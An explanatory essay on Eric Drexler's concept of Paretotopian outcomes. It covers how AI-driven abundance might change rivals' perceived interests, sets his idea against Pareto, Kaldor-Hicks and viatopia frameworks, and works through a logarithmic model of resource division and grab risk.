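# Paretotopian outcomes: futures that almost everyone would prefer to the present, and how new options change interests

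## Where the idea comes from and what it claims

A Paretotopian outcome is an attainable future in which almost everyone is much better off than today and almost no one is worse off. The American engineer Eric Drexler argues that advanced technology, above all artificial intelligence, makes such futures achievable, and that rivals who came to see them as possible would revise their view of their own interests. He wrote in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a 2024 essay in his online series AI Prospects, that "changes in perceived options can change perceived interests". States, companies and factions quarrel over what they believe is available, so if they are badly wrong about that, some of their quarrels rest on a mistake.

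Suppose that two farmers share a stream that can water ten hectares in a dry summer. Each waters five, and they have spent years in court, each trying to win seven. Then a surveyor reports an aquifer under their boundary that could water another sixty hectares. Neither farmer can afford the borehole alone, but if they split the cost and the water, each will have thirty-five watered hectares. Winning in court would add only two more, and a farmer would lose thirty if the dispute made his neighbour abandon the borehole. They drop the case, though neither has become more generous.

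### Options, preferences and interests

Economists represent an actor's preferences with utility, a number that is higher for outcomes the actor likes better. Utility need not rise in proportion to resources. A farmer who goes from five watered hectares to thirty-five has seven times the water, but few people would call him seven times as well off. Drexler therefore uses logarithmic utility, a model in which each doubling of resources adds the same amount of utility.

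A situation is zero-sum when one party's gain is always another's equal loss. Dividing a fixed total is zero-sum because if A's and B's holdings must add up to Q, whatever A gains, B loses. The gain and loss in utility need not be equal. On the logarithmic model, a farmer who falls from five hectares to three loses about one and a half times as much utility as his neighbour gains by rising from five to seven, but their interests are still directly opposed. Dividing the water remains zero-sum after the borehole raises the supply from ten hectares' worth to seventy. Drexler concedes this point in the subtitle of the AI Prospects essay. He claims that the incentive to fight over the division weakens even though the division stays zero-sum.

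A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and no party worse off. It is named after Vilfredo Pareto, an Italian economist and political theorist. When no such change remains, economists call the situation Pareto optimal. The economist John Quiggin, in Crooked Timber's *The most misleading definition in economics* (2015), calls this arguably the most misleading term in his field. It can mislead because "optimal" here means only that nobody can gain without someone else losing. If the stream is the two farmers' only water, every way of dividing it is Pareto optimal, including the one that leaves a farmer with nothing.

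Whether an outcome counts as Pareto optimal also depends on what one counts as possible. Five hectares each looked Pareto optimal while the farmers knew of no other water, but strictly speaking it never was, because the aquifer was under the boundary the whole time. The borehole was already in the feasible set, which is all the outcomes the actors could in fact bring about. The surveyor changed only the farmers' perceived options, which are the part of the feasible set that an actor recognises and takes seriously, plus any options it wrongly believes it has.

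The argument depends on a distinction between underlying preferences and perceived interests, which everyday talk of "interests" blurs. An actor's underlying preferences are what it ultimately wants, whatever the means. For the farmers, these might be a decent income and a farm to hand on, and the surveyor's report did not change them. Perceived interests are the policies and intermediate goals that an actor believes would best serve those preferences, given the options it sees. The farmers' goal of a bigger share of the stream and the lawsuit they pursued to get it were perceived interests, and they gave up both once they knew about the aquifer. So Drexler can expect rivals to change course without expecting them to become better people or to agree about what is good.

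Drexler (2018) applied this reasoning to states in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a conference talk with the same title as the later essay. He said that policies that lead governments to think of fighting over resources in the South China Sea would look absurd to anyone who expected great abundance. The example fits less neatly than the farmers' stream, since governments may care about that sea for security or prestige, and no quantity of fish or gas would settle those concerns. In a note to the 2024 essay, Drexler acknowledges that competition for resources is one of several driving forces of war, and adds that its effects would persist even if the competition itself ended.

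### From a conference talk to a framework

Drexler, born in 1955, came to the subject from engineering. The EA Forum's entry *Eric Drexler* associates him mainly with atomically precise manufacturing, in which machines would build products with control over individual atoms. It also notes that he was a Senior Research Fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford that has since closed. His biography in AI Prospects' *About the Author* presents his work on AI as a continuation of the same systems-level analysis. In his argument about rivals, as in his earlier work, he asks what physics and engineering allow before he asks what people find believable.

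Drexler gave the 2018 talk in London at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. He began by observing that AI systems come out of research and development, which consists of tasks that AI can automate. AI can therefore speed up the making of better AI, and of most other things, until the world is on the verge of an enormous expansion in productive capacity. He added that, with the right groundwork, military and domestic security systems could also become benign in the view of almost all parties. But serious policy discussion could not start from either assumption, because both lay outside the Overton window, the range of ideas that a community treats as reasonable at a given time.

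On a graph of two parties' holdings, he labelled the region where both make very large gains "Paretotopia". He wanted many different policies that could coexist, rather than a single blueprint. These policies would seem acceptable to the US military, the Communist Party of China and billionaires, while also making the rural poor well off.

The essay followed on 13 August 2024, according to Drexler's archive of *AI Prospects*. It is narrower than the talk and mostly concerns how two actors divide resources. It compares what each stands to gain from greed when the total grows by half and when it grows a thousandfold. The essay also uses stricter terms. In the talk, a "Pareto-preferred" future was one that more or less everyone would strongly prefer. The essay keeps that expression for the textbook sense, in which at least one party is better off and no one is worse off, and calls the larger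 and looser idea "Paretotopian outcomes". It adds that prospects for AI can reshape incentives only if people understand those prospects in advance.

Other instalments of Drexler's AI Prospects series cover topics the short essay leaves out. One from July 2024 explains structured transparency, which means revealing agreed facts, such as the absence of an attack force, while keeping other secrets. Two from May 2025 discuss the AI arms race and the use of pressure to bring about deals that benefit both sides. In his introduction to the series, *Rethinking Our Options*, Drexler describes humanity's options as narrower than they seem in the near term, because competition constrains what anyone can do, and broader later, because new capabilities will change what is achievable.

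Around the turn of 2026, Drexler drew twenty-seven articles together in AI Prospects' *Framework for a Hypercapable World*. By "hypercapable" he means a world with a vastly greater capacity to design, produce and deploy complex systems. This version of the argument relies less on abundance, which Drexler says "addresses motivation; it doesn't address security", so he adds two considerations. First, no state can have justified confidence of winning an AI race, which makes a bid for dominance a bet against unknowns. Second, states need defences that work and ways to verify that their rivals are not poised to strike. Drexler says explicitly that none of this is a forecast. He assumes a good outcome and reasons backwards to what it would require, which he calls conditional analysis. His argument therefore doesn't depend on the good outcome being likely, but it fails if one of the requirements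 is impossible.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who has read Drexler on AI for more than a decade, calls this side of Drexler's work "strategic judo". As he restates it in Strange Cities' *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a wide range of outcomes would leave everyone better off than the status quo, arms races are a bad bet by everyone's own standards, and both facts will become easier to see as technology advances. On this reading, Drexler aims to shape the situation so that powerful actors push towards good outcomes for their own reasons. Cotton-Barratt admires the work but lists questions it mostly doesn't address, including how a hypercapable world might go badly wrong. He would like someone to work out which concrete actions would be steps towards or away from a Paretotopian world.

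### Miller's objection to the word

The origin of the word "paretotopia" is uncertain. At a seminar of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, one participant said they had heard Drexler use it for about three years and assumed he had coined it. Others have used it too, including the technologist Juan Benet, whose talk *Crypto Tools for Paretotopia* was about using cryptographic technology to enlarge the pie that competing interests divide.

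At the seminar, the economist Robin Hanson talked about how values drift over time, and Mark Miller, a computer scientist known for his work on smart contracts (agreements that software carries out), took the question about the word. In the session notes, Hanson and Miller's *Value Drift & Paretotropism*, Miller explains that he has dropped "paretotopia" because it implies a state that can be reached. He prefers "paretotropism", which names a motion. Just as a phototropic plant grows towards the light, a paretotropic civilisation tends to grow towards arrangements that its members prefer.

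Miller pictures a graph with Bob's utility on the horizontal axis, Alice's on the vertical, and a dot for the present state of the world. In the region above and to the right of the dot, at least one of them gains and neither loses. Miller expects trouble near the edges of this region, where one party does very well and the other gains very little, because people will fight a deal that benefits them if it seems unfair. The two may also never reach a better state, because one party can come out ahead partway there and lose its reason to continue. Miller sees escrow, reputation, contracts and the rule of law as ways to get both parties to the better state together.

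Miller's idea differs from Drexler's in more than name. Miller describes countless small bargains among people who know almost nothing about what the others are doing, and he cites the fall in extreme poverty as a sign that this process works. Drexler's case depends on actors who anticipate one very large change and consider all of it when they choose. The AI Prospects essay argues that a series of incremental decisions is not the same as a single decision about a transformation, and that growth of several orders of magnitude within a decision-maker's planning horizon would be new. A long record of peaceful trade therefore supports Miller's version more directly than Drexler's.

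### The argument in five premises

Drexler has never laid the case out as a numbered argument, but the talk and the essays contain one:

1. A very large expansion of resources is attainable. Drexler's usual illustration is a factor of a thousand, with AI-driven automation of design and production as the means.
2. Most actors' preferences make a secure share of the expanded total worth far more to them than a larger share.
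3. Actors can obtain these gains without making anyone less secure. Drexler relies here on defensive stability, a condition in which each party can protect itself even against a richer one, so that attack does not pay.
4. Actors now overlook or dismiss this option.
5. Actors who come to see the option will revise their perceived interests, and then their policies.

If all five hold, rivals who stand to gain greatly from the same kind of future will start working towards it. Drexler calls this convergence Paretotopian goal alignment.

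The farmers' settlement could have failed at any of these points. The surveyor might have been wrong about the aquifer. One farmer might have cared more about having the greenest land in the valley than about having water. The pump might have stood on one farmer's land, where he could shut it off. Or both might have known about the aquifer for years and kept suing each other, in which case a report wouldn't have ended the quarrel because ignorance hadn't caused it.

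Drexler supports some of the premises more fully than others. His support for the second comes mainly from the resource model. On the third, he asserts in the 2024 essay that defensive stability is possible despite unequal resources, but leaves the full argument outside the essay's scope. For the fourth, he uses a distinction he drew in London between "credible" technologies, which policymakers are willing to discuss, and "realistic" ones, which physics and engineering permit; in 2018 he thought that the two sets did not overlap. The later AI Prospects synthesis gives an example from his own field. By his account, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences endorsed the physical principles of atomically precise fabrication in 2006 and called for a research programme, but political opposition then buried the report.

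The fifth premise, as listed, is stronger than anything Drexler has written. In the 2024 essay, he writes that a change in perceived options "can" change perceived interests. In the talk, he said he expected reality to give business as usual "a hard shove" one day, and that "we might see a shift" if analysts had prepared good alternatives by then.

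## What counts as a Paretotopian outcome

In the 2024 essay in AI Prospects, Drexler defines Paretotopian outcomes as "accessible futures that would be strongly preferred by a wide range of actors today". He adds that in these futures almost everyone is better off than in the current state and almost no one is worse off. The first criterion is about what actors would choose, including states and companies as well as individuals, while the second is about how people fare. A future can meet one criterion without meeting the other. Every government might welcome a settlement that made a large minority of its own citizens poorer. A future that made every person on Earth richer might still remove several governments from power, and those governments would fight to prevent it.

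### Which futures are accessible

Economists usually use a budget constraint to separate feasible proposals, which rearrange existing resources, from utopian ones, which require more resources than exist. Tyler Cowen (2007), in *The Importance of Defining the Feasible Set*, argues that this distinction begs the question. The people who control those resources will keep using them in the same way unless their incentives change, so a reformer who wants a different arrangement is also asking for different constraints. What looks feasible therefore depends on which facts one holds fixed.

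Cowen's example is Milton Friedman's proposal to abolish price supports for milk. If one holds only chemistry and farming fixed, this reform is easy, whereas the nineteenth-century socialist Charles Fourier's promise of oceans of lemonade is absurd. But neither has happened, and if one also holds present politics fixed, the dairy lobby has some grounds for calling Friedman's proposal utopian too.

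Drexler holds physics and engineering fixed and lets most other things vary, including what governments believe and how they check on each other's military forces. Under those assumptions, a vast expansion that leaves everyone secure may well be accessible. Someone who also holds fixed the present mistrust between the United States and China can accept all of Drexler's claims about technology and still say that it isn't. Cowen describes the same kind of disagreement between a classical liberal and a social democrat. They agree that a large state under wise and benevolent rulers would be best, but only the social democrat thinks it sensible to plan for such rulers.

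Cowen concludes that feasibility comes in degrees. People could easily give a tenth of one per cent more of their income to charity, and they won't all give seventy per cent, but no particular percentage separates a feasible proposal from a utopian one. He thinks advocates should say how feasible they believe their proposals are. Drexler doesn't estimate how feasible Paretotopian outcomes are.

Cowen also separates feasibility from probability. A shopper could spend her whole income on something she dislikes, but she almost certainly won't. Drexler needs this distinction when he says he is not making a forecast, because a Paretotopian outcome can be accessible even if rivals will probably miss it. Cowen also warns against judging a proposal by the good effects of advocating it. Preaching about hell may improve people's conduct whether or not hell exists. Similarly, widespread belief in Paretotopian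 futures might calm rivals, but that would not be evidence that anyone could reach those futures.

Some options, however, depend on belief. In his introduction to the AI Prospects series, Drexler writes that combined developments could create options that, "if widely understood", could become real. The farmers' aquifer existed whether or not they knew about it, but neither could afford the borehole alone, so a farmer who knew about the water could not use it until his neighbour knew too. The accessible futures include some that actors can reach only together.

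### Strong preferences and the people who lose

A Pareto improvement can be trivial, since one person gaining a penny is enough if nobody else loses. Drexler's word "strongly" rules out such cases, although he sets no threshold. On his logarithmic model, a person whose resources grow five-hundredfold gains about nine doublings, while a person who gets ten per cent more gains about a seventh of one. Having to change jobs or move house could easily cancel the smaller gain. A forecast of a large gain can also be far too high without the person ending up worse off.

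Under the strict Pareto test, one person who would lose can block a change that benefits billions. Drexler's looser version removes that veto by requiring only that "almost" everyone prefer the outcome. But it has no stated limit on exceptions, and excepting even one per cent of humanity would leave out some eighty million people.

Some apparent losers might gain. An extortionist, for example, might earn more from honest work in a far richer economy than he took by threats. In the 2018 talk, Drexler proposed abolishing poverty while keeping relative wealth as it is, and said he was serious. Billionaires would still be the richest and would build starships, while the poorest people would have "only" orbital spacecraft. Fewer people would have to lose something they value, because the rich could keep their rank.

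A dictator who values command over his subjects is harder to accommodate, because he can't keep it if they are to be free. Drexler's "almost no one" leaves room for him to lose, since he is one person in eight billion. But if he has an army and nuclear weapons, he is also one of the actors whose cooperation matters most, so ignoring his interests is much less safe than ignoring the extortionist's. In Drexler's definition, "almost everyone" is a count of people, but "a wide range of actors" has to include those who could wreck the outcome.

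Now suppose that a single government gains control of the most advanced AI, makes everyone a hundred times richer and treats them kindly, but answers to nobody. Drexler would have grounds to reject this outcome despite the gain in wealth. In the 2018 talk, he said that mitigating oppression is harder than ending poverty, and that people object to others having great wealth and security because those others tend to use them at everyone else's expense. The government's subjects are richer, but they have lost their protection against whatever it does next, and its kindness in the first decade is little assurance of how it will treat them decades later, perhaps under a new leader.

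People would judge this future differently. A citizen of a democracy would lose political power she now has, while someone who already lives under an unaccountable ruler would have no such power to lose and might strongly prefer the rich autocracy to the poor one. The case fails as a Paretotopian outcome mainly under the first sentence of the definition, because all other governments, which are among today's actors, would lose the means to resist.

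### Actual gains and possible compensation

Suppose instead that output grows a thousandfold and one man keeps all of the growth, while everybody else lives exactly as before, billions of them in misery. This is Pareto optimal, since nobody else can gain unless he gives something up. It is also a Pareto improvement on today, since he gains and no one loses. But it is far from Paretotopian, because almost everyone is no better off. An outcome can also be Paretotopian without being Pareto optimal. If the world wasted half of a thousandfold expansion and shared the rest widely, almost everyone would be hundreds of times richer, even though many people could still gain at no one's expense.

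Another test, from the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, lies behind much cost-benefit analysis. *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, explains that a change passes if those who gain could fully compensate those who lose and still come out ahead. They don't have to pay the compensation. Kaldor had in mind the repeal of England's Corn Laws in 1846, which hurt landowners and helped people who bought bread. He thought that whether to compensate the landlords was a political question, on which an economist as such could hardly pronounce. *CBA Generalized* reports that economists have been split over the test ever since. Some accept it and therefore cost-benefit analysis, while others accept only Pareto efficiency unless the economist openly states the value judgements used to weigh one person's gain against another's loss.

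The test also has a logical flaw, which Tibor Scitovsky found in 1941. When a change increases the total of one good and reduces the total of another, the change can pass the test and then, once it has happened, reversing it can pass too. This can't occur if the supply of every good rises, but an AI-driven expansion might multiply manufactured goods while shrinking wilderness.

A thousandfold expansion would easily pass the Kaldor-Hicks test, because the winners could afford to compensate almost anyone. It would be Paretotopian only if the losers actually ended up better off. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models the difference with two groups of workers. AI complements the work of the first group, whose wages rise, and substitutes for the work of the second, whose wages fall. Total output grows, so a tax on the first group could fund payments that leave both groups better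 off, but without those payments the second group is poorer.

In this model, the smallest transfer that produces a Pareto improvement returns the second group to its old wage. Suppose, with invented figures, that the groups are equal in size and that AI raises one wage from 100 to 180 and cuts the other from 100 to 70. A transfer of 30 leaves them at 150 and 100. Nobody is worse off than before, but half the workforce has gained nothing from a large rise in output, which falls well short of what Drexler means by a Paretotopian outcome.

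### Better than today, or better than the alternative

Drexler measures gains from the current state, which has the advantage of being observable. But actors choose between futures, and keeping the present may not be an option. Suppose the farmers have no aquifer, and each waters five hectares from a stream that is drying up. In ten years it will water only two hectares each, or four if they build a shared reservoir. Both would gladly build it, but they would still end up with less than they have today, so the reservoir isn't a Paretotopian outcome on Drexler's baseline.

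Using the present as the baseline can also make an agreement seem more acceptable than it is. A rising power may refuse a settlement that would make it thirty times richer than it is today if it expects to become forty times richer by going its own way. To predict whether actors will accept an agreement, we need to compare it with what each expects to happen without it.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) similarly argues that developing superintelligence, AI that would far surpass human abilities, is risky, but so is going without it. Without it, some 170,000 people will continue to die every day, and nearly everyone now alive will be dead within decades. A person who is well today can't choose to stay that way, because her current state will change whatever anyone decides.

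In a footnote to the definition in AI Prospects, Drexler concedes that it leaves out the deep disruption of human affairs that seems inevitable in any future with great technological capability. He calls the question of whether any realistic future, taken as a whole, is better than the past or present "in practice a moot point", but maintains that the implications for goal alignment remain.

This reply supports Drexler's argument about incentives better than it supports his definition. The argument requires only that rivals prefer this future to the others they could get. If every available future brings roughly equal upheaval, upheaval gives them little reason to prefer conflict, and each still does better with a secure share. (A slower path might bring less upheaval.) The definition, however, requires almost everyone to be better off than they are today. A woman who becomes a hundred times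 richer but loses her profession, her town and most of what she knew how to do might not be, and Drexler does not try to settle the question.

Using the present as the baseline also seems to favour whoever benefits from current arrangements. In 1800, freeing slaves without paying their owners would have failed the strict Pareto test, because the owners would have lost. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, observe that since the agricultural revolution most people have lived in societies with practices such as slavery, the subjugation of women and cruel punishment, and that often even the victims didn't see these as wrong. A baseline set in any of those societies would have protected somebody's wrongful gains, and there is no good reason to think that a baseline set today would be different.

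A defender of Drexler can answer that the baseline is today's holdings because today's holders can block a deal, whether or not they deserve what they have. The definition also lets some people lose, and if total wealth grows enormously, an injustice can end without lowering its beneficiaries' standard of living. This is a good answer to the charge that Drexler endorses the status quo, but it doesn't make the outcome just. If the descendants of a dispossessed people become five hundred times richer while the land stays with those who took it, nearly everyone involved may prefer that future to the present, but the descendants would still have a claim to the land.

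### When each person's prospects improve

A plan can improve everyone's prospects and still end very badly. Bostrom begins with a simple model in which people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps their death rate at that of a healthy twenty-year-old, and they live about 1,400 more years on average. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. If the probability of disaster is x, launching superintelligence gives people an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years, x would have to be below a third.

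Bostrom then builds more cautious models, noting, for instance, that few people would stake their lives on a coin flip to double their remaining years. He also deliberately leaves out future generations. But the difficulty is clearest in the simple model, where everyone's life expectancy rises from 40 years to 700 even with a fifty per cent risk that everyone dies. Each person's prospects improve greatly before the event, but afterwards either everyone is much better off or everyone is dead.

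Economists call a judgement based on prospects ex ante and one based on results ex post. In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) argue that improving everyone's prospects isn't always enough. They imagine two boys, Adam and Bill, who will go blind without treatment. One medicine would leave both with a considerable impairment, scored at 0.8, where 1 is full sight. The other would leave one boy with perfect sight and the other with a severe impairment, scored at 0.65, and each boy is equally likely to get the better result. The second medicine gives each boy an expected score of 0.825, so it is better for both ex ante.

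Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve say that a stranger who could give the boys either medicine should choose the first. They assume that she rightly cares more about whoever ends up worse off. If she knew which boy would be the unlucky one, she would choose the first medicine for his sake, whether it was Bill or Adam. So she should choose it even though she doesn't know which boy it will be.

Judging by prospects has a further problem. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* shows that a person's prospects can depend on how we identify that person. For example, Adam and Bill can each expect 0.825, but "the boy who will see worse", who is either Adam or Bill, can expect only 0.65.

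The same reasoning counts against a race for dominance. Suppose two equal rivals hold one unit of resources each, and new technology will raise the total from two units to two thousand. They could share equally, which would give each about ten doublings. Or they could race, with even odds, and leave the loser with a tenth of a unit. The winner would gain about eleven doublings and the loser would lose more than three. On average, each rival would gain almost four doublings, so both would prefer the race to the present, even on the logarithmic model. But one of them is certain to lose nine-tenths of what it has, so neither outcome of the race is Paretotopian.

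Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve point out that their argument doesn't apply when everyone's fortunes rise and fall together, as in Bostrom's gamble. Full information would favour launching in one case and holding back in the other, so one can't infer the right choice in advance. In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey (2009) argued that when a risk creates no inequality, the evaluator should follow what everyone prefers. He suspected that people who want to avoid a general catastrophe no matter what are really worried about the generations that would never follow. This worry doesn't arise in his model because the population already includes everyone relevant, including future people. A gamble with extinction that only the living have approved doesn't meet that condition.

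People alive today wouldn't all approve the same gamble. Bostrom notes that old, sick or poor people have reason to want superintelligence sooner than young, comfortable people do. A ten-year wait might take away nearly all of an 85-year-old's chance of living to benefit from it, but very little of a student's. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* adds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity. If so, the approval of today's powerful actors is weak evidence that a risk is worth taking for humanity.

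It is simplest to use the word "Paretotopian" only for outcomes, as Drexler's wording suggests, and not for the policies that might produce them. A policy with a ninety per cent chance of general prosperity and a ten per cent chance of extinction is a gamble, and one of its possible results is Paretotopian. Calling that result accessible doesn't settle how much risk anyone may take to reach it.

### Those who are not among today's actors

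Drexler's definition refers to today's actors, but a future would also affect many others. Unborn people have no current state, so they can't be better off than they are now. Judging whether their lives will be good, or how many of them there should be, requires another standard. If a population's value is the sum of its members' wellbeing, a small, delighted population may be much worse than a vast, moderately happy one, but other theories reverse that ranking. Today's actors could agree unanimously on either future.

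Animals exist now, so a future can be better or worse for them than the present. Moorhouse and MacAskill write that tens of billions of animals live in misery every year because of farming, and that this suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over the past few centuries. A future with ten times as many factory farms could be Paretotopian if "everyone" means every person, but not if it includes animals. Including them makes the definition far more demanding.

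Digital minds, if there are ever any with interests of their own, raise a harder version of the problem, since they might greatly outnumber humans. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe two possible errors. The first is that humans might own such beings and use them like any other software, making their lives much worse than they could have been. The second is that digital beings might receive full voting rights, multiply faster than humans and soon control most of society, which would be a disaster if human values have some special importance. Requiring the consent of everyone alive today would not prevent the first error, because the arrangement might suit all of them very well.

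Drexler could include animals and future people in "everyone", but they can't bargain. He argues that rivals might take account of each other because each can make trouble for the rest. Animals and future people can't make trouble for today's actors, so their interests will be considered only if some of those actors care about them.

### Pleasing everyone alive and reaching the best future

The ending "-topia" suggests a perfect society. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), William MacAskill contrasts three ways of thinking about where society should go. A utopian works out the ideal end state and aims for it. MacAskill objects that many past utopias now look dreadful, and that ours would probably look just as bad to wiser descendants. A protopian, in the futurist Kevin Kelly's term, solves the most urgent problems one at a time without any picture of the destination. Karl Popper earlier called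 this approach "piecemeal engineering". MacAskill thinks it is inadequate for the arrival of superintelligence, when many huge problems will come at once and people will have to decide which to solve first.

His own proposal, viatopia, is a halfway stage at which a society is heading for something close to the best possible future, even if nobody can yet say what that future will look like. Such a society might have material abundance, very little risk of catastrophe, the ability to avoid war, and institutions that keep options open and help people reflect on their values.

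Drexler would accept much of that list, and he also declines to draw up a blueprint. But the standard for a Paretotopian outcome is the present, while the standard for a viatopia is the best future that could follow it. A rich and peaceful world that had stopped examining its values might be Paretotopian without being a viatopia. A society that postponed powerful technology for a century to think carefully about how to use it could be an excellent viatopia, but people who are ill today and would die waiting for cures have little reason to prefer it to the present. Miller's "paretotropism", which involves many small improvements and no final state, is closer to protopia than to either.

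A Paretotopian outcome could still fall far short of the best possible future. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live on Earth and beyond, all very happy and free to do almost anything that harms no one else. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital beings suffer very little. Nearly all of today's actors would surely prefer this future to the present, but Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that on most plausible moral views it would probably achieve less than half of what humanity could.

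Their scale gives extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1. "Best feasible" means better than 99.99 per cent of possible futures, weighted by likelihood. They set the values in between by comparing futures with gambles. For example, a future is worth less than 0.5 if an even chance of the best feasible future or extinction would be better than having that future for certain.

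One of their arguments is about scale. If value rises in proportion to the resources that people put to good use, even an ideal civilisation that filled the Milky Way would achieve only about one part in twenty billion of what was possible, because humanity could affect roughly twenty billion galaxies. Another is that the value of a future may work like a product of several factors, perhaps including happiness, freedom and diversity, so that a low score on one spoils the whole. In their toy model, each factor takes a random value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average score on each is 0.5, but the average product is only about 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the others still reaches only 0.034, though the people living in it might notice nothing wrong.

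One can resist this by rejecting the scale. If common-sense utopia is worth less than a half on it, we should prefer a sixty per cent chance of the best future and a forty per cent chance of extinction to the certainty of that happy world. Few people would, and Moorhouse and MacAskill grant that their view is not intuitively obvious. They look for moral theories on which a wide range of futures would come close to the best, and find that such a theory must limit how much good humanity can add to the universe, set that limit fairly low, and let goods offset bads before applying it. They think theories of this kind have serious problems. Someone who finds the gamble monstrous may reasonably reply that having to accept it is a worse problem.

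The other reply is that Drexler describes a future that rivals could agree to pursue and their descendants could go on improving, and he never claims it is the best one. This reply works only if the agreement leaves those descendants room to improve it. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that the first settlers of space may take essentially all the resources that humanity will ever reach, perhaps within decades if AI drives a very fast industrial expansion. A treaty that divided those resources among today's powers could make every signatory richer than it had ever hoped to be, but leave later generations nothing to reallocate if they decided the division was a mistake.

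## How a much larger total changes the contest over shares

Drexler argues that abundance weakens the incentive to fight over a division, using a model in which two actors, A and B, divide a total of resources, Q. The essay in AI Prospects shows the model in diagrams for Q = 1, 1.5 and 1,000. Adding numbers to the diagrams makes it easier to see how much of the claim follows from arithmetic and how much depends on further assumptions.

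Each actor starts with 0.5. Utility is the natural logarithm (ln) of an actor's holdings, so each doubling adds ln 2, or about 0.69. An actor that ends up with a share s of the total gains ln(sQ/0.5), which gives these changes in utility:

| Total | Takes 50% | Takes 90% | Left with 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +0.59 | −1.61 |
| 1.5 | +0.41 | +0.99 | −1.20 |
| 1,000 | +6.91 | +7.50 | +5.30 |

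If the total rises to 1.5, an equal division gives A and B 0.75 each. But if A takes 90 per cent, B gets only 0.15, less than a third of the 0.5 it started with. If the total rises to 1,000 and A still takes 90 per cent, B gets 100, which is 200 times its starting holding and leaves it far better off than it is today.

A could also be greedy by taking all the growth and leaving B with its original 0.5. In the 2018 talk, Drexler pointed out that the kind of greed that is worse for B changes as the total grows. B does better if A takes only the growth when the total is 1.5, but by the time it reaches 1,000, B does better if A takes 90 per cent of everything. A rule that merely protected current holdings would leave B with one two-thousandth of that larger total.

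A larger share is still valuable when the total is much larger. Moving from half the total to 90 per cent adds ln(0.9Q/0.5) − ln(0.5Q/0.5) to A's gain. Q cancels out, leaving ln 1.8, or about 0.59, at every total, so an actor who could take the larger share without any risk would still do so. But this increase becomes smaller relative to A's whole gain as the total grows. When Q is 1.5, the larger share more than doubles A's gain, from 0.41 to 0.99. When Q is 1,000, it raises the gain from 6.91 to 7.50, or about nine per cent.

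### What a failed grab would cost

Since the prize stays the same, any change in behaviour has to come from risk. Drexler said in the talk that "greed brings risk", meaning that trying to take nearly everything provokes a conflict that a fair offer would avoid. Suppose a grab either succeeds and gives A 90 per cent of the total, or fails and returns A to its starting 0.5. If the chance of failure is p, grabbing brings an average gain of (1 − p) × ln(1.8Q), while sharing equally brings a certain gain of ln Q. Grabbing has the higher average gain only if p is below ln 1.8 / ln(1.8Q).

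At a total of 1.5, this break-even risk is about 59 per cent, so A should grab even if failure is slightly more likely than success. At 1,000, it is about 8 per cent. A government that put its risk of failure at 15 per cent would therefore grab at a total of 1.5 but share at 1,000.

Drexler went further in 2018 and said that, allowing for risk, the gains from trying to grab everything are negative. With these numbers, they are negative only compared with a fair share. Even at a fifty per cent risk of failure, the grab at 1,000 brings an average gain of about 3.7, far better than the present. So the argument works only if A believes that a fair share is really on offer. If A expects B to grab first, it will compare its own grab with something much worse than half.

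The break-even risk also depends on how much A keeps if the grab fails. If A keeps only a tenth of its starting holding, the figure drops to about 18 per cent at a total of 1.5 and 6 per cent at 1,000. If instead the expansion goes ahead whoever wins, and a failed grab leaves A with 10 per cent of the new total, the break-even risk is ln 1.8 / ln 9, or about 27 per cent. This figure is the same at every total because growth multiplies the winner's and the loser's holdings alike.

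A larger total therefore discourages a grab only to the extent that fighting endangers the expansion itself. The AI Prospects essay mentions global destruction as a possible consequence of fighting, and a nuclear war would certainly endanger the expansion. A contest over patents, export rules or access to chips might not, since the technology could keep advancing throughout. The logarithm also gives unreasonable results for extinction, because it falls without limit as holdings approach zero, so even a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing everything would outweigh any gain. Including extinction requires giving it a finite value, and the answer then depends on that value.

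A larger total discourages B from resisting as well as A from grabbing. Suppose A announces that it will take 90 per cent. B can accept a tenth, or it can resist and either win an equal share or end up back at 0.5. At a total of 1.5, B should resist, because a tenth would leave it worse off than it began. At 1,000, accepting is worth 5.30 and winning half is worth 6.91, so B should resist only if its chance of success is above about 77 per cent. If A sees this, it may judge its risk of failure to be below 8 per cent after all.

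Drexler can answer that people don't calculate this way when someone treats them unfairly, and Miller expects them to fight deals that would benefit them. This is plausible, but the deterrent then comes from human resentment rather than the resource model. In the model alone, A and B both become more cautious, which doesn't show which of them gives way.

### Why the gains have to arrive as one prospect

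In a note to the AI Prospects essay, Drexler imagines someone who receives $100,000 a year to spend on herself. In one case, this amount will either stay at $100,000 or rise to $200,000. In the other, it will rise to either $100 million or $200 million. The two differences are equal in the logarithmic model because each is a doubling, but Drexler thinks most people would care far more about the first. He concludes that the value of a difference depends on the position from which a person judges it.

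If he is right, the extra 0.59 overstates how tempting 90 per cent of a thousandfold total would seem today. He gives no experimental evidence, though the intuition about the two incomes is hard to dispute. But people's standpoints change. A woman who has lived on $100 million a year for a decade may well regard another $100 million much as she once regarded a second $100,000, so an agreement that seemed generous to her beforehand could come to seem worth breaking.

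This is why Drexler says it is important that decision-makers face what is in effect a single choice about a large expansion. Seventeen successive expansions of 50 per cent multiply the total by almost a thousand. If A decides afresh each time, looks no further than the next expansion, and risks only that expansion's growth, it will face a break-even risk of 59 per cent seventeen times and never one of 8 per cent. By the end, A may be hundreds of times richer and never have had a strong reason to share.

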